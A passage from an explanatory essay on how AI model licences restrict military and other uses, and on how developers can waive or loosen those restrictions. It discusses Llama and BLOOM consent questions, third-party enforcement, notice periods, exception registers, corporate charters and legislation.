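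Meta has probably already given permission. In his November 2024 post, Clegg offered Llama to US agencies and "private sector partners supporting their work". He introduced his list of companies with "including", so a contractor not on the list but working for the army should qualify. A start-up building a demonstration product for no particular customer would have a weaker claim. Clegg did not mention modified versions of Llama, but one of his examples was Scale AI's further training of the model, so Meta evidently meant to allow them.

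A blog post can count as permission if the rights holder published it and the licence requires nothing more formal. If Meta later objected, a contractor could argue that it had relied on the post. But the post has no end date and no list of permitted uses, and Meta could withdraw the permission for future work. A careful contractor would send Meta a detailed request through its case-by-case procedure and keep the reply.

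Meta's Llama 3 policy requires users not to "allow others to use" the model for forbidden purposes, and the delivery company would be bound by a similar promise. If it gave the contractor a copy for the convoys, it might break that promise unless Meta's exception covered suppliers as well as contractors. The company should get its own written permission from Meta.

Before publishing the model, the delivery company could refuse the contractor by keeping the file to itself. After publication, whether it can refuse depends on the terms it set for its modifications. If it attached only Meta's licence, the contractor could argue that the company had adopted Meta's rules along with any exceptions Meta made. The company could reply that nothing in the licence lets Meta waive a restriction on the company's behalf. The company has the better argument, but its position would be much clearer if it had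 published its modifications under its own licence with a military ban, which the Llama 3.2 licence does not forbid.

Refusal might not delay the convoys for long, because the contractor could start again from Meta's original model and pay someone to train it on lorry routes.

### The same request for an OpenRAIL model

BLOOM's licence has no weapons clause, so using the model to plan convoys would not require an exception. But suppose a company trains BLOOM on immigration case files and publishes the resulting model. A defence contractor wants to use that model to predict which asylum applicants will commit fraud, a use the licence forbids.

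The company that trained the model cannot give permission alone. BLOOM's licence requires it to include the use restrictions in any agreement with the contractor, so waiving them would break the company's own licence. But the company can refuse the contractor or add further restrictions to its own modifications, such as a ban on weapons work.

The contractor must therefore seek consent from the upstream licensor, but it is unclear who can give it. BigScience defines the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", and "each Contributor" grants the copyright licence. Contributors include anyone whose work the project accepted into the model. On a literal reading, the contractor may need consent from every contributor who owns a right in BLOOM, or from that person's employer.

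In its guidance on the general version of the licence, BigScience tells users who believe a forbidden use is harmless to contact the licensor, who can authorise that specific case. The RAIL Initiative lists two BigScience working groups as in charge of the licence, one on legal and ethical questions and one on model governance. Being in charge of the licence's text does not make these groups owners of the model, and nothing in the licence lets them give away a contributor's rights.

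Having many owners may not protect the restriction. Under US copyright law, each co-owner of a joint work can grant a non-exclusive licence without asking the others, although they must share the profits. A contractor seeking a licence to BLOOM without the restriction would therefore need only one willing co-owner if the model is a joint work, but would need all the relevant owners if its contributors own separate parts. British law generally requires the consent of every co-owner, so the number of owners who must agree could depend on the country.

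### Giving outsiders a say

Divided ownership can make a restriction harder to reverse if the contributors keep separate rights. Thousands of people and companies hold copyright in Linux, the open-source operating system kernel. Anyone who wanted to move all of it to a new licence would have to trace them and get their consent or replace their code. An AI project could create the same obstacle by letting contributors keep their rights and giving no one the power to license them all. BLOOM comes close to this arrangement, but nobody appears to have tested whether it would stop a waiver.

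Such an arrangement also makes mistaken restrictions hard to remove. BLOOM's licence forbids using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. If someone trained a version that did these things safely, a clinic might need permission to use it from contributors who had changed jobs, lost interest or died. A company that wanted to lift a military ban would face the same obstacle, but it could avoid it by training a new model that it owned outright.

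An independent steward could correct a mistaken ban more easily. The developer would transfer its rights to a separate organisation, or give that organisation the sole power to grant exceptions. The Free Software Foundation holds the copyright in many GNU programs because contributors assigned it. In AI, stewards mostly maintain licence texts, and many are developers themselves. The RAIL Initiative governs some of the licences, but Stability AI and the research group CompVis govern the one written for Stable Diffusion. The engineering association IEEE has published a standard that McDuff and colleagues think could make the clauses more consistent. Neither governing a licence text nor publishing a standard would stop a developer from waiving a clause in a model it owns.

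A real steward would need money for lawyers and some protection against capture by its donors. The developer would lose the power to sell exceptions, which few companies are likely to give up for a valuable model.

A licence could also let outsiders enforce the ban, as Mitchell suggested. His stronger licence would require developers further down the chain to enforce the terms and report suspected breaches to the original developer. Someone who could sue over a breach might also be able to oppose a waiver. In US contract law, the original parties can lose the power to cancel a promise once the person it benefits has relied on it or sued over it. But someone living under a drone's flight path has probably never read the licence or relied on it. The licence would therefore need to state that the developer cannot waive the ban without the consent of a named group, such as a human rights organisation.

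A lawsuit is testing whether outsiders can enforce an open-source licence that does not expressly give them that right. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and later asked for the source code of software inside it, which the licence, the GPL, requires distributors to share. It sued in 2021 as a buyer, not as an author of the software. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), a California judge ruled in February 2026 that the case must go to trial, partly because the parties disputed the licence's intent. The trial was due in August, but no verdict has come to light.

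The nonprofit would have trouble proving a financial loss, though the court could order Vizio to hand over the code. Someone enforcing a military ban would want an order to stop the use, which is much harder to get against a government. Letting outsiders enforce the licence would also expose ordinary users to lawsuits from strangers, so cautious companies might avoid the model.

### Making changes and exceptions public

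Developers could take the less demanding step of promising to publish any proposed loosening of a restriction sixty days before it takes effect, with the old and new wording side by side. Anthropic announced and explained its September 2025 changes in advance, but no major developer is known to have promised a fixed notice period for relaxing a military ban. Such a promise would be stronger in a contract with customers than in a blog post, because the company could delete the post when it removed the ban.

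Outside archives already catch some changes that companies do not announce. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* has tracked the terms of generative AI services since November 2025, checking 56 documents from 12 services twice a day. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* tracks 59 AI platforms. These archives can record a change only after the company publishes the new terms, and they cannot cover private contracts.

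A notice period would briefly delay the correction of a mistaken ban. Anthropic used to have a blanket restriction on political uses of Claude. Users complained that it also limited policy research, civic education and political writing, so the company narrowed it to deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. With sixty days' notice, those users would have waited two more months. A developer could exempt new bans from the notice period to respond quickly to a newly discovered danger.

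A developer could announce every change to its public policy and still not reveal exceptions in private contracts. To disclose those, it could keep a public register listing the customer, permitted use and end date of each exception. No AI company is known to do this fully. Meta named fourteen partners in November 2024, but news of similar access for four allied countries came from a Bloomberg report, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

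Armed forces would object that a register could reveal their capabilities or plans, and some might choose a supplier that didn't publish one. A developer could partly address this by publishing only the number and type of exceptions. American technology companies already report, in broad numerical bands, how many national security demands for user data they receive. A register would also help a company notice a badly drafted ban. If it had granted fifty hospitals an exception for the same harmless work, it should probably change the rule.

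### Company charters and legislation

A company could put a restriction in its charter, the founding document that shareholders and directors must follow. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, changing a charter normally requires approval from both the board and the shareholders, and the charter can require more than a simple majority. The amended charter is a public record. A board resolution is weaker, because a later board can usually repeal it without shareholder approval.

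No major AI developer is known to have put a military ban in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit, but they could believe that arming a democracy serves the public. Requiring a shareholder vote to remove a ban offers little protection when one person controls the vote, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Requiring a supermajority could solve that problem, but it would let a minority of shareholders keep a mistaken ban in place for years. Investors might also pay less for a company that had ruled out a large group of customers.

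Legislation could require every developer to adopt any of these measures, including notice periods and registers. It could also prohibit certain military uses directly, as some proposals in Congress would. Lawmakers have already given legal force to some promises that companies wrote themselves. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* criticises this approach because companies still decide what the commitments contain and check their own compliance.

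A law that only made companies keep their published restrictions could give developers another reason not to ban military use. A developer that included a ban would risk a penalty if it later dropped it, while one that released its model under Apache 2.0 would not face that risk. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting a minimum standard for everyone, but if they got the standard wrong, developers and users would have to wait for them to amend it.

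### Are reversible clauses still useful?

BigScience argues that restrictions deter misuse even when nobody is enforcing them, because the licensor could start enforcing them at any time. Mitchell agrees that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well, at least on people who read the terms and can be held to account by a court or public opinion. On this view, a clause does some good even if the licensor can later remove it. It shows other developers what responsible behaviour looks like, gives military customers a reason to stop and ask, and lets the public see when a company changes its mind.

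Developers have copied one another's clauses. McDuff and colleagues found that most licences shared at least a tenth of their pairs of neighbouring words with some other licence. But developers did not copy everything. DeepSeek, for example, left out BigScience's clause on law enforcement. PEReN, a French government centre that supports digital regulation, prefers open models whose licences rule out unethical uses. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also followed one another in relaxing their terms, all within about thirteen months. The norm against military work was apparently too weak to withstand competition for defence contracts.

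Restrictions have slowed some customers. The Pentagon, which needed Anthropic's cooperation to get new versions of Claude, spent months negotiating over the company's two bans. The researchers who built ChatBIT already had Meta's model weights, and there is no sign that Meta's ban on military use delayed them.

A written clause makes a change visible only if the company edits a page that people are watching. Journalists noticed within days when OpenAI and Google deleted restrictions, but the publicity did not lead either company to restore them. Few people noticed when DeepSeek dropped its military ban by releasing R1 under the MIT licence.

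The best evidence for the defence is OpenAI's amendment of March 2026, which strengthened the surveillance terms of its Pentagon agreement after many users had deleted ChatGPT. Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon business over a flat ban on mass surveillance of Americans, which gave the public a stricter standard to compare with OpenAI's terms. Anthropic could have deleted that ban at any time, but the ban still probably helped to improve a competitor's contract. The improvement covered surveillance of Americans, many of whom were customers and could leave. OpenAI announced no change to its weaker wording on autonomous weapons, whose likely targets are mostly foreigners with much less influence over the company.
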